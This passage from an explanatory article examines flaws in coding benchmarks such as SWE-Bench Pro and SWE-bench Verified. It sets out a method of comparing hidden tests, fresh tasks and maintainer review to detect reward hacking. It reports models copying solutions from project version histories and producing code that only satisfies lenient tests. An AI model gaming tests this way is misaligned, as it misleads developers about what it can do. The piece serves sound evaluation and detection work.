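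OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a review by engineers identified 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

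SWE-Bench Pro also shared an exploit with SWE-bench Verified, the test it was meant to replace. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A developer who used it to check a SWE-bench Verified score could have missed models that copied solutions on both tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version from October, documents the exploits its creators observed and includes countermeasures.

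### Locating an exploit with several measures

Two or three other measures of the same capability, each with different weaknesses, can narrow down the cause of a gap. For example, a developer could compare a coding score with stronger hidden tests of the same code, maintainers' opinions of that code, and results on new tasks whose automatic tests are of the same quality as the original ones.

| Cause | Hidden tests | New tasks | Maintainers' review |
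|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers published fixes | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| The code satisfies only the original tests | Gap | No gap | Gap |
| The code works but is untidy | No gap | No gap | Gap |
| The hidden tests are too strict | Gap | No gap | No gap |
| An exploit works on every measure | No gap | No gap | No gap |

A memorized fix passes hidden tests and code review because a competent person wrote it, but it doesn't help with a new bug. Code that exploits lenient tests fails hidden tests and review, but the same trick works on new tasks with equally lenient tests. The last row would look the same if the model had really improved, so the method can only detect exploits that fail on at least one measure.

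When several causes are present, their effects add up. Suppose that, on the training metric's scale, the gaps are 10 points on hidden tests, 8 on new tasks and 22 on review. If the hidden tests are sound, about 8 points come from remembered fixes and about 10 from code that satisfies only the original tests. Reviewers should also object to that code, which would account for 10 of the 22 points on review and leave 12 for code quality.

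These estimates are rough because each subtraction adds noise. If every gap has an independent standard error of 4 points, the 95% interval for the 12 points for code quality runs from about 1 to 23. Adding measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. With three independent comparisons at the 5% level, a model that isn't reward hacking has a 14% chance of triggering at least one. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.4 standard errors lowers this to about 5%.

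### One coding benchmark checked three ways

Researchers have checked SWE-bench Verified with all three kinds of measure, but on different models, so the results are better evidence about the benchmark than about any one agent.

The hidden tests come from *SWE-ABS*. Its strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' previously passing solutions, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Both sets of tests check the same code, so remembered fixes cannot explain the drop, but honest mistakes in the solutions could.

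*SWE-rebench* (2025) automatically collects recent bug fixes to use as new tasks. It compares open models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with their scores on tasks from March and April 2025. Clean reference models, meaning ones not trained on the SWE-bench fixes, could separate the effect of memory from a difference in difficulty. They are hard to find because the original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and its fixes were public before then. OpenAI's evidence that models can recite some fixes is more direct, but it does not show how much memory raises their scores.

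The review by maintainers comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Its most useful feature is a baseline. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which changes came from people, and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 before comparing them with the test scores, which is the same kind of conversion that reference models provide.

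The conversion reduces the gap from 35 points to 24. The published averages imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the automatic tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%. Dividing 23% by the human baseline of 68% gives 34%. But that baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, so its true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

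The baseline may also be too favourable to humans. Unlike the original developers, the agents had only one attempt, and a maintainer might recognise a fix that is already part of the project. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents.

Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of what the maintainers objected to, though the studies used different agents. If a fifth of the passing solutions are wrong, as the strengthened tests suggest, and maintainers accept the rest as often as they accept human work, they should accept about $0.8 \times 68\% \approx 54\%$ of passing solutions. They accepted about 40%. The remaining difference could come from untidy code, which was one of their recorded reasons for rejection, or from errors that even the strengthened tests miss.

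Part of the gap METR found between test scores and acceptance is irrelevant to a developer who only wants to measure whether the agent fixed the bug, but all of it matters to one who wants code that a project would accept, whether or not the agent exploited anything. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading models of their time were included. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current ones.

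Acceptance by a maintainer is also an imperfect measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow software and found that only one in nine included a performance test. Most of the tests in the accepted fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave maintainers no evidence that the fix worked. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At the time of acceptance, the changes that later needed repair looked nearly the same as the others. Agents and people may work on different kinds of problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate code quality, but tracking later repairs does reveal faults that the tests and review missed.
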